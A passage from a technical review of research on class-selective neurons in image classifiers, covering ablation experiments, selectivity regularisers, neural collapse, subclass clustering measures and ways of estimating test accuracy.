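In recent experiments on vision transformers, removing neurons that merely respond strongly also did little damage. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, removed one neuron per layer, either the most active one in each layer or a set chosen for having the greatest joint influence on the correct answer. The table gives the change in ImageNet accuracy, in per cent.

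| Model | Most active neurons | Jointly chosen neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | +0.07 | −2.40 |
| ViT-B-32 | −0.15 | −3.81 |
| ViT-L-32 | +0.16 | −5.28 |
| MAE-B-16 | −2.80 | −26.50 |

Wang and colleagues used each image's correct label to choose a new set of neurons for it, so the figures don't mean that a fixed set of a dozen neurons supports a quarter of MAE-B-16's accuracy. However, images of the same class tended to share influential neurons, and similar classes had similar sets. *ReMem* (2025) also removed single neurons from the upper layers of vision transformers and found signs that different neurons, or small groups of them, specialised in different classes.

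In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured each neuron's contribution, which combines how strongly it responds with how that response affects the output. A strongly active neuron can have no effect on the output, or can lower the score of the predicted class. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites data as a sum of a few learned patterns, to find groups of neurons that contributed together.

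Melander and colleagues could eliminate recognition of a class in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, by removing fewer neurons when they chose groups by contribution rather than by activation. Removing 2 per cent of a layer's feature maps greatly reduced recognition of black widow spiders and left other classes largely unaffected. Choosing by contribution also worked better in the transformer ViT-B, but removing neurons was less effective there than in convolutional networks. They suggest that their way of combining a neuron's values across image patches may not suit transformers.

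*Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) looked for sets of connected neurons that represent a concept. Removing these sets from transformers lowered accuracy by 33.85 points on average, compared with 0.81 points for the same number of random neurons. Removing neurons can therefore greatly reduce accuracy in transformers too, if researchers choose the neurons by their connections or their effect on the output.

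Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual classes. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) removed attention heads linked to gender bias. Accuracy rose by 7.6 points for "doctor" and fell by 5.4 for "nurse", while the average over 19 affected classes held steady. Attention heads are much larger than neurons, so this result doesn't show how much any one neuron matters.

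### Zero or the average?

The value that replaces a neuron's activation can change which neurons look important. Suppose a selective neuron has an activation of 10 on images of one class in ten and 0 on the rest, while an unselective neuron always has an activation of 5. Setting the selective neuron to zero affects only the images of its class, but setting the unselective one to zero lowers an input to the next layer by 5 on every image. That may reduce accuracy a lot, even though a constant activation carries no information about the class.

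Replacing each activation with the neuron's average reverses this. The unselective neuron stays at 5. The selective neuron is set to 1, which removes most of its response to its own class and adds a false response to every other class.

Zeroing can therefore make selective neurons look less important than they are. Morcos and colleagues set neurons to zero when they tested whether selectivity was related to importance, as did Zhou, Kanda, Meyes, Bau and their colleagues in their own experiments. Repeating the correlations with neurons set to their average activations instead would be useful, particularly in early layers, where the negative relationship was strongest.

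### Removal after training

Removing a neuron from a trained network shows whether the network uses it, but not whether the network could have learned without it. Training adjusted the other neurons' weights while that neuron was present. If it had been absent from the start, the others might have learned to perform the same function.

Meyes and colleagues showed that a network can easily compensate for lost filters. They removed a quarter of the filters from either of the two most important layers of VGG-19, then retrained the layers after it. One pass through the training images brought the network within 1 percentage point of its original top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses. When they repeated the removal and retraining until about 80 per cent of the layer's filters were gone, the network still recovered to within 4 points.

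Removing neurons from a trained network can also fail to identify those that were useful only early in training. A selective neuron might help the first layers learn and then become redundant once other neurons have learned the same features. Testing this requires changing selectivity during training. Leavitt and Morcos did this by adding a term to the training objective that raised or lowered selectivity.

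## Does a network need selective neurons in order to learn?

A network can learn to classify images with much less class selectivity than it normally develops, and in one case reducing selectivity improved accuracy on new images. Raising selectivity above its usual level lowered accuracy in all three networks that Leavitt and Morcos studied. A strong penalty on selectivity does lasting harm if it starts at the beginning of training and stays on, but little harm if it starts one epoch later.

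### The selectivity regulariser

Because removing neurons after training can't answer this question, Leavitt and Morcos controlled selectivity during training. They added a selectivity term to the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

loss = −Σ_c y_c log(ŷ_c) − α μ_SI

The first term is the standard cross-entropy loss. For each class c, ŷ_c is the network's predicted probability, and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. An image adds 0.69 to the loss if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if that probability is 0.9.

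In the second term, μ_SI is the mean class selectivity index over the convolutional layers:

μ_SI = (1/L) Σ_l (1/U_l) Σ_u SI_u

L is the number of layers, U_l is the number of neurons in layer l, and SI_u is the index of neuron u. Averaging within each layer first stops the widest layers from dominating the overall mean. If one layer has 64 neurons that average 0.2 and another has 512 that average 0.6, the two-step mean is 0.40, while a mean over all 576 neurons would be 0.56.

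The sign of α determines whether training rewards selectivity (positive) or penalises it (negative), and its magnitude determines how strongly. At α = −1, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss. The method works because the index is differentiable, so the training procedure can calculate how a small change in any weight would affect it. The index was computed separately for each batch of images during training.

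### Lowering and raising selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks from different random starts for each setting. They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, and trained ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Mean selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 to 0.22 | rises from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
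| ResNet20 | 0.22 to about 0.09 | no change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 to about 0.01 | falls by about 2% |
| VGG16 | 0.35 to about 0.07 | falls by 0.5% |
| VGG16 | 0.35 to 0.03 | falls by about 1% |

A neuron with an index of 0.35 responds about twice as strongly to its top class as to the average of the others. At 0.01, it responds only 2 per cent more strongly. ResNet20 could therefore classify CIFAR-10 nearly as well as usual with neurons that, on average, barely favoured any class.

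The evidence that selectivity does harm is weaker than the evidence that networks can do without most of it, which comes from three architectures and two datasets. ResNet18's gain of 2 points appeared on only one dataset. The penalty on selectivity may also have improved accuracy on new images just by making it harder for the network to fit quirks of the training images, in which case a penalty on something else might have helped as much.

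Raising selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest positive α Leavitt and Morcos tried. ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25 per cent at α = 5, roughly half its normal level. They checked two other possible causes. In ResNet20, the pressure toward selectivity had left some neurons permanently silent, so they replaced the ReLU with a version that lets part of each negative value through. This revived all the silent neurons, but accuracy still fell steeply. They also checked whether neurons were getting high selectivity scores by responding to very few images. At α = 0.7, ResNet20 had lost 5 per cent of its accuracy, yet most of its neurons still responded to more than 80 per cent of images.

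The effect of lowering selectivity depended on the layer. In ResNet18, penalising selectivity in only the first three layers improved accuracy, while penalising it in only the last three improved accuracy by less than half a point, and only over a narrow range of α. In ResNet20, a penalty on the first three layers had little or no effect, and one on the last three lowered accuracy. Selectivity therefore seems more useful near the output, where the network assigns the image to a class.

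### Did selectivity move to combinations of neurons?

A network could keep the penalty low without losing any information about the classes. Suppose one neuron responds only to cats and another only to dogs. The network could replace them with one neuron that computes their sum and another that computes their difference, plus a constant to keep it positive. The sum neuron would respond equally to both animals. If the difference neuron averaged 11 for cats and 9 for dogs, its index would be only 0.1 when comparing those two classes. The next layer could recover both original signals by adding and subtracting.

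Leavitt and Morcos first tested for this with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of neurons in two layers that correlate most strongly. It gives a distance of zero if rotating, stretching or shifting one layer's activations can turn them into the other's. Networks trained from different random starts never match exactly, so Leavitt and Morcos used the distances between networks with the same α as a baseline. The distances between penalised and ordinary networks were larger than this baseline at every negative α in ResNet20, and at every one except −0.1 in ResNet18. The gap grew with the strength of the penalty.

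The penalised networks therefore weren't just ordinary networks with their neurons remixed. The distance doesn't show how they differed, since any other difference between the networks could also increase it.

Their second test measured selectivity directly. For each layer, they searched for a set of perpendicular directions, as many as the layer had neurons, with the highest possible mean selectivity. This maximum was always higher than the selectivity of the neurons themselves, but it fell as the penalty grew. The penalty had therefore reduced selectivity in combinations of neurons too.

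The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum barely changed. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that the penalty has less effect there because these layers are so close to the output. An accurate network must keep some selective directions there, because the output layer calculates each class score as a weighted sum of the neurons before it, and these sums have to favour the right class.

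The test could also have missed a few highly selective directions in other layers, because it averages over all the directions in a layer. If 10 directions in a layer of 512 had an index of 0.9 and the rest had 0.1, the mean would be only 0.12. The search also left out sets of directions that aren't perpendicular to each other, and any nonlinear combination of neurons.

Adding a constant to a neuron's activation lowers its index without changing how well it separates the classes. The penalty seems to have done more than this, because it also lowered precision, the share of a neuron's top images that belong to one class. Adding a constant can't change precision, which depends only on how the neuron ranks the images.

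### The first epoch

Leavitt and Morcos mostly kept the penalty constant throughout training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, varied its timing in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and tracked selectivity in its four successive groups of layers, called modules. The early jump in selectivity came after 2,000 batches, about a fifth of the way through the first epoch. It faded within a few epochs in the first three modules, but not in the last.

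To find out whether the early rise was useful, they penalised selectivity in the first three modules at different times. Most of these runs lasted 20 epochs.

| Penalty | Result |
|---|---|
| α = −1 from the start | little different from no penalty |
| α = −20 from the start, kept on | much lower accuracy, with no recovery by epoch 60 |
| α = −20 from the start, off after four epochs | accuracy recovers by about epoch 20 |
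| α = −20 after one to five epochs, kept on | almost as accurate as with no penalty |

A penalty 20 times as strong as the one that worked best for ResNet18 therefore did little harm, as long as the network had one epoch without it. The penalty did lasting harm only when it was strong both at the start and afterwards. This suggests a weaker conclusion than that of Ranadive and colleagues, who conclude that early selectivity is necessary for successful training. In their recovery experiment, a network that didn't develop selective neurons in the first epoch caught up once the penalty was removed, but it should have stayed worse if it had needed them that early.

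The size of the penalty may also explain some of the harm. A network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy loss of about 6.9. At α = −20, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds another 7. A new network can reduce this total by making its neurons respond alike to everything, with little harm to its performance because it hasn't learned anything yet. After an epoch of normal training, doing so would destroy useful features and raise the cross-entropy loss. Penalizing some other property equally strongly from the start would help show whether selectivity is what matters.

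ImageNet's many classes create another problem. A random batch of 256 images, their standard training size, contains about 226 of the 1,000 classes, most with a single image. If they calculated the index on each batch, as Leavitt and Morcos had done, the penalty would have discouraged almost any difference in a neuron's response between images, not just a preference for a class. The ResNet18 experiments, by contrast, had about 20 images per class in each batch. Leavitt and Morcos had described extending the method to many classes as an open problem.

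Rewarding selectivity during the first four epochs, or during the first alone, lowered accuracy too. ResNet18 and ResNet34 also did worse when the selectivity penalty began at the start of training rather than after five epochs, although in these smaller networks the early rise in selectivity appeared only in the last two modules.

### Shortcuts through a nearly linear network

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the early layers become selective because the network is almost linear when training begins. A stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can, so early and late layers would do similar work at this stage, and all of them would learn to favour particular classes at the same time. ResNets also have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past later layers, so the last layers could use crude class signals directly from the early ones. Once the later layers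 had learned better features, the early layers would no longer need to be selective.

Their evidence is that early and late layers represent images in similar ways during the first few epochs and then diverge. They measured this with centred kernel alignment, which is high when two layers treat the same pairs of images as similar. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because skip connections alone could make the layers look alike by passing the same features forward, even if those features were far from linear. The measure also can't show whether the later layers use the selective neurons.

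Ablation provides some evidence that the network uses selective neurons. Removing the most selective neurons did more damage in early epochs than in later ones, clearly so in the first and third modules. But in each of the first three modules, removing random neurons did more damage than removing selective ones at every stage of training. Selective neurons may therefore have mattered more early in training than later, but they were never the neurons the network relied on most.

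*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) supports parts of the explanation. It reports that skip connections carry simple features, such as colour detectors, from early layers to the end of a ResNet, and that complex features tend to emerge later in training. Because it concerns visual features in general, it does not show that skip connections also carry class signals.

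*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) suggests another possible cause of selectivity. It analyses a mathematical model of a two-layer ReLU network and finds that the neurons tend to respond unequally to the two classes during training. As a result, the network learns background features along with the useful ones, even when the background is unrelated to the label. A linear network in the same setting doesn't learn the background features. Neurons can therefore come to favour a class even in a network too shallow for shortcuts through many layers, and the nonlinearity may play a part.

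The rise and fall may also be specific to class selectivity. *IRIS* (2026) tracked selectivity for the angle of edges in a large vision transformer. The early layers developed it very early in training and kept it, while the deeper layers gradually lost it. In ResNet-50, the early and middle modules lost class selectivity and the last one kept it. Ranadive and colleagues call their account speculative and say the mechanism is not yet understood.

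### Robustness to altered images

Selectivity can make a network better or worse at handling altered images, depending on the alteration. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested networks on images with corruptions such as noise and blur. Penalising selectivity at α = −2 raised ResNet18's average accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images from 13.5 to 17 per cent. Accuracy improved for all 15 types of corruption, and the results were similar after they adjusted for differences in accuracy on clean images. ResNet20 improved on 14 of the 19 types in the corrupted version of CIFAR-10.

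The result was the opposite for adversarial changes, which are small changes to the pixels calculated from the network's own weights to cause as much error as possible. Networks with low selectivity were more vulnerable to them, and a small change to the image altered their output more. In highly selective networks, the effect of a pixel change on a neuron varied more from image to image, which may leave an attacker fewer dependable targets.

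Leavitt and Morcos also tested the reverse relationship. Training on adversarial images raised selectivity, while AugMix, a method that trains on mixtures of altered images, lowered it. They conclude that cause and effect run both ways. But both training methods change more than selectivity, so these experiments are less direct than those with the regulariser. Selectivity made no difference on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because they fool classifiers.

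Nobody seems to have directly replicated the regulariser or early-training experiments since 2024. In the closest later test, *Beyond Interpretability* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied monosemantic features, which respond to only one kind of thing. They trained ResNet-18 without labels on 100 ImageNet classes, then fitted a linear classifier to its final features. To get monosemantic features, they either applied a sparse autoencoder or kept the features non-negative during training. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for classifiers trained with correct labels and with 90 per cent of the labels wrong.

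| Features | Correct labels | 90% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8 | 34.4 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 66.2 | 45.9 |
| Non-negative | 66.7 | 48.1 |

Networks with monosemantic features also did better on noisy images. This seems to contradict the earlier corruption results, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues changed only the final features, whereas Leavitt and Morcos penalised every convolutional layer. Selectivity in early layers might make a network less robust, while selectivity in the last layer might make it more robust. Testing this would require applying the regulariser to one part of the network at a time and measuring accuracy on corrupted images.

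Researchers have the same disagreement about other kinds of model. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) proposes detecting monosemantic neurons during training and suppressing them. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) argues for encouraging them in language models, and reports that making features less correlated improved training on human preferences across three datasets. Neither paper uses the class selectivity index, so they don't establish whether image classifiers need class-selective neurons. Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity in much larger vision models, but they did not change it during training.

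### Making claims about selective neurons testable

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argues that researchers have trusted selective neurons too readily because they are easy to understand. One example is a "sentiment neuron" in a language model, which appeared to track whether a review was positive or negative. Removing it barely affected the model's ability to label sentiment.

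The claim that selective neurons are "the foundation" of a network's function is too vague for any experiment to refute. The prediction that such neurons exist is testable but weak, since they could exist without being useful. A better prediction is that removing them will lower test accuracy.

The strongest version of Leavitt and Morcos's hypothesis specifies how much accuracy should fall and on which images. If single neurons matter, removing one that is selective for curves should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to its selectivity. If combinations matter more, removing a curve-selective direction should do more damage than removing any single neuron. They also recommend measuring effects instead of relying on striking pictures, and checking that explanations help people predict what a network will do.

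If the shortcut explanation is right, a similar network without skip connections should show a smaller rise in early selectivity, and penalizing selectivity during the first epoch should harm it less.

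## Why does selectivity predict accuracy in one study and not in others?

Both findings can be true because the studies measured different properties of different neurons. Networks whose best neurons separate subclasses well tend to be more accurate on new images, but networks can lose most of their class selectivity with little harm to accuracy. These results would conflict only if the two kinds of selectivity rose and fell together, and nobody seems to have measured both in the same networks.

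The table compares the subclass measure c1, which Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer used, with the ablation experiments of Morcos and colleagues and the regulariser of Leavitt and Morcos.

| | Subclass measure c1 | Ablation | Regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | a subclass against the rest of its superclass | a class against all others | a class against all others |
| Statistic | gap between means, divided by spread | ratio of means | ratio of means |
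| Summary | best few neurons per subclass | each neuron separately | average over the convolutional layers |
| Comparison | between networks | between neurons in one network | between networks |

### Subclasses and classes

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer regard the earlier results as consistent with their own. If neurons that distinguish between images of the same class improve accuracy, it makes sense that class-selective neurons are unnecessary. But this reasoning assumes that a class-selective neuron responds alike to all images of its class, and a neuron can score high on the class selectivity index without doing so.

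A neuron in a network trained on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 could respond only to flowers, and equally to all of them. Its class selectivity index would be 1, but it wouldn't distinguish roses from tulips. A second neuron that responded only to roses would also have an index of 1, but it would separate roses from other flowers perfectly. A third that responded equally to roses and to one subclass in each of the other 19 superclasses would separate roses from other flowers just as well, but its index would be 0.

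The two properties are therefore independent rather than opposite. A penalty on class selectivity would apply equally to the rose and flower neurons, but not to the last neuron. A real class-selective neuron's activation can also vary a lot within its class. AlexNet's monarch butterfly unit has an index of 0.92, but Gale and colleagues found that its activation on monarchs ranged from 0 to 95, with a mean of 39.2.

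### Ratio of means or gap over spread

The choice of statistic can reverse the order of two neurons even when both are scored on the same class.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on the class | 6 on 10% of images, 0 on the rest | mean 3, standard deviation 0.1 |
| Activation on other images | always 0 | mean 2, standard deviation 0.1 |
| Class selectivity index | 1 | 0.2 |
| Gap over spread | 0.33 | 5 |

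Neuron A has a mean of 0.6 on the class and 0 elsewhere, so its index is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1. Its standard deviation on the class is 1.8, so its gap over spread is 0.6 / 1.8 = 0.33. Neuron B has an index of (3 − 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.2 and a gap over spread of 1 / 0.2 = 5. A threshold of 2.5 on neuron B would separate the class from everything else almost without error. Neuron A produces no false positives, but it misses 90 per cent of the class.

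The index also depends on where a neuron's pre-activations lie relative to zero. Suppose training lowered all of neuron B's pre-activations by 2, so that they averaged 1 on the class and 0 on other images. If they follow a bell curve, the ReLU would leave a mean activation of about 0.04 on other images, and the index would rise from 0.2 to 0.92. The gap over spread, calculated from pre-activations, would still be 5.

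The way each study reduces a feature map to one number has a similar effect. Suppose a map has 64 positions, all with an activation of 1, and a rose in the image raises one of them to 10. The maximum rises from 1 to 10, but the average only to 1.14. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer used the maximum, whereas Leavitt and Morcos used the average, which can hide a strong response to a small part of the image.

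In some layers, the index barely distinguishes between neurons. Gale and colleagues found that 1,487 of the 2,239 units they examined in AlexNet's fc7 layer scored above 0.9 on it, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9.

But the statistic can't be the whole explanation. Neuron B would score high on mutual information, and Morcos and colleagues got similar ablation results when they used that measure instead of the index.

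### The best neurons or the average neuron

A network can have a low average selectivity and still contain a few highly selective neurons. ResNet20 lost only about 2 per cent of its accuracy when the regulariser cut its mean selectivity index to about 0.01. The mean would be 0.01 if 2 per cent of the neurons had an index of 0.5 and the rest had an index of 0. In a network with 700 neurons, 2 per cent would be 14 neurons, more than one for each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10.

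The regulariser results therefore show that a network doesn't need many class-selective neurons, but the averages alone can't rule out that it needs a few. The distinction may matter less for c3, the measure based on variation within a class, which still ranked residual networks well when averaged over nearly half of their neurons. Nobody seems to have tested whether the class selectivity index of a network's best few neurons predicts its accuracy.

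### Between networks or within one

Another difference is that the ablation experiments compare neurons within a network, while the subclass study compares whole networks. Suppose an accurate network has two neurons with selectivity scores of 1.0 and 1.4, and a less accurate one has two neurons with scores of 0.4 and 0.6. In each network, removing the less selective neuron lowers accuracy by 2 points and removing the more selective one lowers it by 1 point. Selectivity then predicts which network is more accurate, even though the more selective neuron matters less in both.

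Leavitt and Morcos blur this distinction when they describe the 2018 work as showing that a network's generalisation correlates negatively, or not at all, with the selectivity of its units. The ablation part of that work compared neurons within a network. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos warn against extrapolating from single neurons to networks. Their example is the work of Amjad and colleagues, in which selectivity seemed unimportant when neurons were removed one at a time but mildly useful when many were removed together.

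This difference could fully reconcile the subclass study with the ablation experiments, but not with the regulariser results, which came from changing whole networks. Those results most likely differ because the regulariser penalised selectivity for whole classes, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for separating subclasses.

### Why separating subclasses might help

Intraclass clustering might improve accuracy because flowers have few visible features in common, so a single rule for "flower" might have to rely on accidental details of the training photographs. Features that describe roses are more likely than those details to apply to a new rose.

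Carbonnelle tested whether such features carry over to a new task, using artificial data with 30 clusters divided between two classes. One network learned a random assignment of clusters to classes, then a different assignment from only 1,500 examples. It reached 88.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 81.0 per cent for a network without the earlier training. About half of the cluster pairs that shared a class in the second task would have been in different classes in the first, so the network had already learned to separate them. But the earlier training used ten times as many examples, so some of the gain may have come from the extra data.

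### Neural collapse

Ordinary training seems to erase the differences between images of a class, which is surprising if separating subclasses helps. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training networks after they had learned to classify every training image correctly. In the last hidden layer, the activations for the images of each class converged towards a single point. The researchers called this neural collapse.

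The usual measure of this convergence is:

NC1 = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

C is the number of classes. Σ_W describes how images vary around the mean of their own class, and Σ_B describes how the class means vary around the overall mean. The symbol † marks a generalised inverse, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix. For a single neuron, the measure is W/(C·B), where W is the variance within classes and B is the variance between them.

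Collapse should therefore lower c3. If all classes are equally common and vary equally, the ratio in c3 is √(W / (W + B)). This is 0.71 when the two variances are equal, but only 0.01 when W is a ten-thousandth of B. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer found a sharp fall in c3 in the penultimate layer, averaged over 64 networks of equal depth. c3 can still predict accuracy because it is computed from the best neurons in the whole network, and most layers don't show this fall.

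Collapse doesn't necessarily change c1. Suppose a neuron scores 1.5 for roses, with a gap of 1.5 and two standard deviations of 0.5 each. If training shrinks all three to a hundredth of their size, the gap becomes 0.015 and each standard deviation 0.005, so the score is still 1.5.

When Yang and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five, the images first formed ten clusters and only later collapsed into five. The original classes were still visible after 1,000 epochs. With the official superclasses of CIFAR-100, the original classes separated only partially. Bicycles and motorcycles mixed together but stayed apart from buses and trains.

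Yang and colleagues found this structure in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG. Yet c3 predicted accuracy especially well in Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer's VGG networks. This suggests that c3's ability to predict accuracy doesn't depend on fine structure in the last layer, although those VGG networks were trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels rather than merged ones.

Yang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer can separate two clusters that share a label. The proof requires far fewer training examples than the cube root of the number of values in each example. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, whose cube root is about 14.5, so the theorem doesn't cover a realistic training set.

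The evidence on whether collapse improves accuracy is mixed. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) found that texture classifiers with less variation within classes tended to have higher test accuracy. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) found several settings where more collapse on the training images was associated with lower test accuracy, and that images outside the training set did not collapse in the same way. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) gives an upper limit on the difference in within-class variance between training images and new ones, which halves only when the number of training images per class quadruples.

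Collapse is also often incomplete. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) cites measurements of the ratio of variance within classes to variance between them. The ratio was about 1/10,000 on MNIST but above 1 on a subset of ImageNet.

These results may be compatible if the direction of variation within a class matters. Variation that makes a flower look like a vehicle is harmful, but the differences between roses and tulips need not be. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) requires variation within a class to collapse only along directions that affect the decision. In *BioCLIP 2* (2025), a model trained to recognise species kept the variation within each species in directions perpendicular to the differences between species.

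NC1 measures variation only along the directions in which the class means differ. The means of five classes can differ in at most four independent directions, so in a layer with 512 neurons, NC1 could reach zero while images of the same class still varied in the other 508 directions.

### Selectivity with invariance

In *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) studied a case where some variation within a class is a nuisance. They trained networks to name both an object and its viewing angle, then tested them on combinations missing from the training images. For example, a network might see a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side in training, then have to recognise a Thunderbird from the side.

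They measured selectivity with the same ratio of means as Morcos and colleagues, but combined it with invariance. After scaling a neuron's activations to run from 0 to 1, they defined its invariance to viewpoint as 1 minus the difference between its highest and lowest average activation across viewpoints of its preferred object. The specialisation score of a neuron that prefers an object is:

specialisation = √(selectivity × invariance)

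A neuron that responds fully to a Thunderbird from the front, and to nothing else, has a selectivity of 1 but an invariance of 0, so its specialisation is 0. A neuron that averages 0.9 on Thunderbirds from every angle and 0.3 on other cars has a selectivity of only 0.5, but an invariance of 1 and a specialisation of 0.71. The second neuron would be more useful for recognising a Thunderbird from a new angle. For neurons that prefer a viewpoint, the specialisation score uses invariance to the object instead of invariance to the viewpoint.

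Madan and colleagues varied the number of object and viewpoint combinations in training while keeping the number of images constant. On their car dataset, with five car models and five ranges of viewing angle, more combinations led to higher median specialisation and better accuracy on unseen combinations. Two separate networks, one for objects and one for viewpoints, also had higher specialisation and much better accuracy on unseen combinations than a single network that shared layers between the tasks. Doubling the width of the shared network made little difference, so the separate networks' advantage was not just due to having more neurons.

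These results suggest that not all variation within a class is useful. A neuron whose response to a Thunderbird changes with the viewing angle could raise c3 but would lower specialisation. The c1 measure is closer to specialisation because it rises with the gap between subclasses and falls with variation inside each one.

However, specialisation did not predict ordinary test accuracy, measured on new images of combinations seen in training. Training on more combinations increased specialisation but lowered this accuracy. The shared networks also matched or slightly outperformed the separate ones on these images. Madan and colleagues changed the training data and the architecture rather than specialisation itself, so either change could have improved accuracy on unseen combinations in some other way.

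### Correlation and cause

No published experiment seems to have raised subclass selectivity directly in an image classifier and measured the effect on accuracy. Pirovano and colleagues came close by training networks on finer labels, but this gave the networks extra information and helped only in some settings.

Carbonnelle controlled a broader property, the angle by which each layer's weights rotate from their starting values during training. Networks with larger rotations consistently generalised better. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, larger rotations also made the patterns learned by individual neurons more prominent. Carbonnelle acknowledges that the link to clustering depends on the hypothesis that rotation measures how fully the neurons have been trained.

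A direct test could add c1 to the training objective, as Leavitt and Morcos did with the class selectivity index. Calculating c1 requires subclass labels, so a second set of networks would need to be given the same labels but no reward for selectivity. A third set could be rewarded for separating random groups of images within each class. If only the first set improved, that would be good evidence that separating real subclasses helps. c3 doesn't require subclass labels, but a network could raise it by responding more strongly to lighting or background.

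An easier test would be to train networks on the CIFAR-100 superclasses with the existing regulariser and then measure c1. If c1 stayed high as class selectivity fell, this would support the view that the two literatures concern different properties. If both fell while accuracy held steady, subclass selectivity would seem less likely to be a cause of good generalisation and more likely to be a by-product of whatever produces it.

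## How do neuron-based predictors compare with other ways of estimating test accuracy?

Testing a network on a few hundred labelled images that it has not trained on is usually simpler and more accurate than using any neuron-based predictor. When no such images are available, neuron-based measures compare well with other measures computed from the training images, but most of them only rank networks by expected accuracy, and researchers have tested them on few kinds of network. If new images are available without labels, other methods can estimate accuracy as a percentage from the network's confidence or its agreement with a second network.

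### Labelled images

If a network classifies 80 per cent of images correctly, its measured accuracy on n random images has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / n). With 1,000 images the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so the measured accuracy falls within about 2.5 points of the true accuracy 95 per cent of the time. With 10,000 images it is 0.4 points.

Suppose one network is 1 point more accurate than another, and exactly one of the two is right on 10 per cent of images. Testing both on the same 1,000 images would rank the more accurate one higher about 84 per cent of the time. The subclass measure c1 ranked about 86 per cent of its pairs correctly, but many of those pairs may have differed in accuracy by much more than a point.

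A held-out set becomes less reliable when people use it to choose among many networks. If 100 networks were equally good and their measurement errors were independent, the highest score would exceed the true accuracy by about 3.2 points on average. A second set of images, kept for the final choice, fixes this.

Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, note that when a dataset is small, setting aside labelled images to choose a network leaves too few for training. They also suggest that a good predictor could replace the validation set in automatic searches for better architectures. Existing labelled images are also a poor guide to accuracy if the network will be used on a different kind of image.

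A held-out set also can't explain why a network generalises. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) describes it as providing a sharp estimate of error but being "essentially silent" as a theory.

### How many labelled images is a measure worth?

Jiang and colleagues introduced the granulated Kendall coefficient in a study whose main collection of networks allows a rough conversion. The collection has 2,187 networks for CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three values for seven hyperparameters. They trained each network until its loss reached about 0.01, because otherwise the training loss alone could have predicted which networks generalised well.

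The benchmark is a ranking of the networks by their true generalisation gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy) with random error added. The table compares it with some of the measures studied. The spectral bound and path norm are theoretical complexity measures computed from the weights. A negative coefficient means networks with a higher complexity score tended to generalise better, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

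| Ranking based on | Granulated coefficient | Coefficient over all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.434 | −0.537 |
| Number of weights | −0.154 | −0.175 |
| Path norm | 0.311 | 0.373 |
| Sharpness, worst shifts | 0.516 | 0.484 |
| True gap, with a random error of 5 points | 0.256 | 0.438 |
| True gap, with a random error of 2 points | 0.487 | 0.714 |

At 80 per cent accuracy, a test on 400 labelled images has a standard error of 2 points, and a test on 64 has a standard error of 5 points. Sharpness therefore did slightly better than testing each network on 400 labelled images when networks differed in one hyperparameter, but only slightly better than testing each on 64 over all pairs. Using the same images for every network would make the labelled test more precise. The coefficients for c1 and c3 can't be converted this way because they come from different networks.

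Rules of thumb can also rank networks. Jiang and colleagues ordered the values of each hyperparameter by how well they expected the resulting networks to generalise, placing larger learning rates ahead of smaller ones, for example. The seven rules average 0.588 when each is applied to pairs of networks that differ only in the hyperparameter it covers, higher than the granulated coefficient for sharpness. Someone who knows how two networks were trained may therefore not need a measure if only one setting differs. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer compared c1 and c3 with sharpness but not with rules like these. Both c1 and c3 scored a perfect 1.00 on data augmentation, but a rule of thumb might also do well there.

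### What an average can hide

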